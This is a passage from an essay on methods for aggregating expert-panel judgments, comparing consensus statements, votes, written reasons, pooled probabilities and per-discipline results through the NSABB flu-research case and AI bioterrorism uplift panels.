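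| | Original panel | After replacing one member |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on whether it is above 10% | No, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 |
| Median | 5% | 40% |
| Mean | 22% | 31% |
| Mean of the domain scientists | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Mean of the AI specialists | 50% | 50% |

Replacing one person reverses the vote and multiplies the median by eight, but barely changes the separate results. The company also learns from the separate results that it should first find out why the two fields disagree.

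Writing a consensus text makes members find out what they agree on, and officials can act on it immediately. Even in the bird flu case, all 18 members agreed that the government urgently needed better rules for such research, and a joint statement was a good way to say so. A consensus text works badly for disputed questions, because members can agree on a vague sentence while meaning different things by it. In December 2008, a US commission wrote that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* notes that the commission's report arguably did not substantiate this prediction. "More likely than not" could have meant 51% or 95%. It is also unclear what would have counted as using such a weapon. In 2013, for example, a man posted letters containing the poison ricin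 to Barack Obama and others, without killing anyone.

Votes make dissent visible, and they are useful when someone has to choose between a few actions. Butler and Ledford reported that within hours of the NSABB's decision, the editor of *Nature* said he intended to publish Kawaoka's paper as soon as possible. But a vote mixes members' estimates of risk with their values. A member who thinks misuse is very unlikely might still vote against publication because a pandemic could kill millions, while another who thinks it more likely might vote in favour because of the public health benefits. Twelve votes out of 18 therefore don't mean a 67% chance that publication is safe. An uplift panel that votes on whether a model is "too dangerous" has the same problem, and should collect its members' probabilities before the vote.

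Written reasons make a vote much more informative. The NSABB's minority explained that it disagreed about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was and how soon the benefits would come, so readers could see which experiments or data might settle the matter. Reporting how many members on each side worked on flu, without naming them, would also have helped.

Calculating expected harm requires pooled numbers, and unlike vague text, they can be scored later for accuracy. But they are also the result that makes it easiest to overlook disagreement among the experts. In a 2005 paper quoted by Baxter and colleagues, Edieal Pinker observed that most of Lugar's experts put the risk of nuclear attack between 10% and 50%, and that the top of this range would justify five times as much spending on defence as the bottom. A planner who saw only the average could not know the range was so wide. Righetti avoids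 this problem in his model of AI and bioterrorism by plotting his own low, middle and high estimates next to the median of his reviewers' estimates for each.

Reporting results separately by discipline seems the most informative choice for a mixed panel, but it has drawbacks. If a panel has only two AI specialists, one unusual recruit could completely change the result for their field. Someone who has worked in both fields doesn't fit in either group. Members who know that the organisers will publish a figure for their field may feel that they have to defend it, like the proponents whom the earthquake panels tried to turn into evaluators. A company that receives one estimate of 3% and another of 50% can choose the one it prefers. The panel can make that harder by also publishing a pooled figure, calculated by a rule that it announced before anyone gave an estimate.
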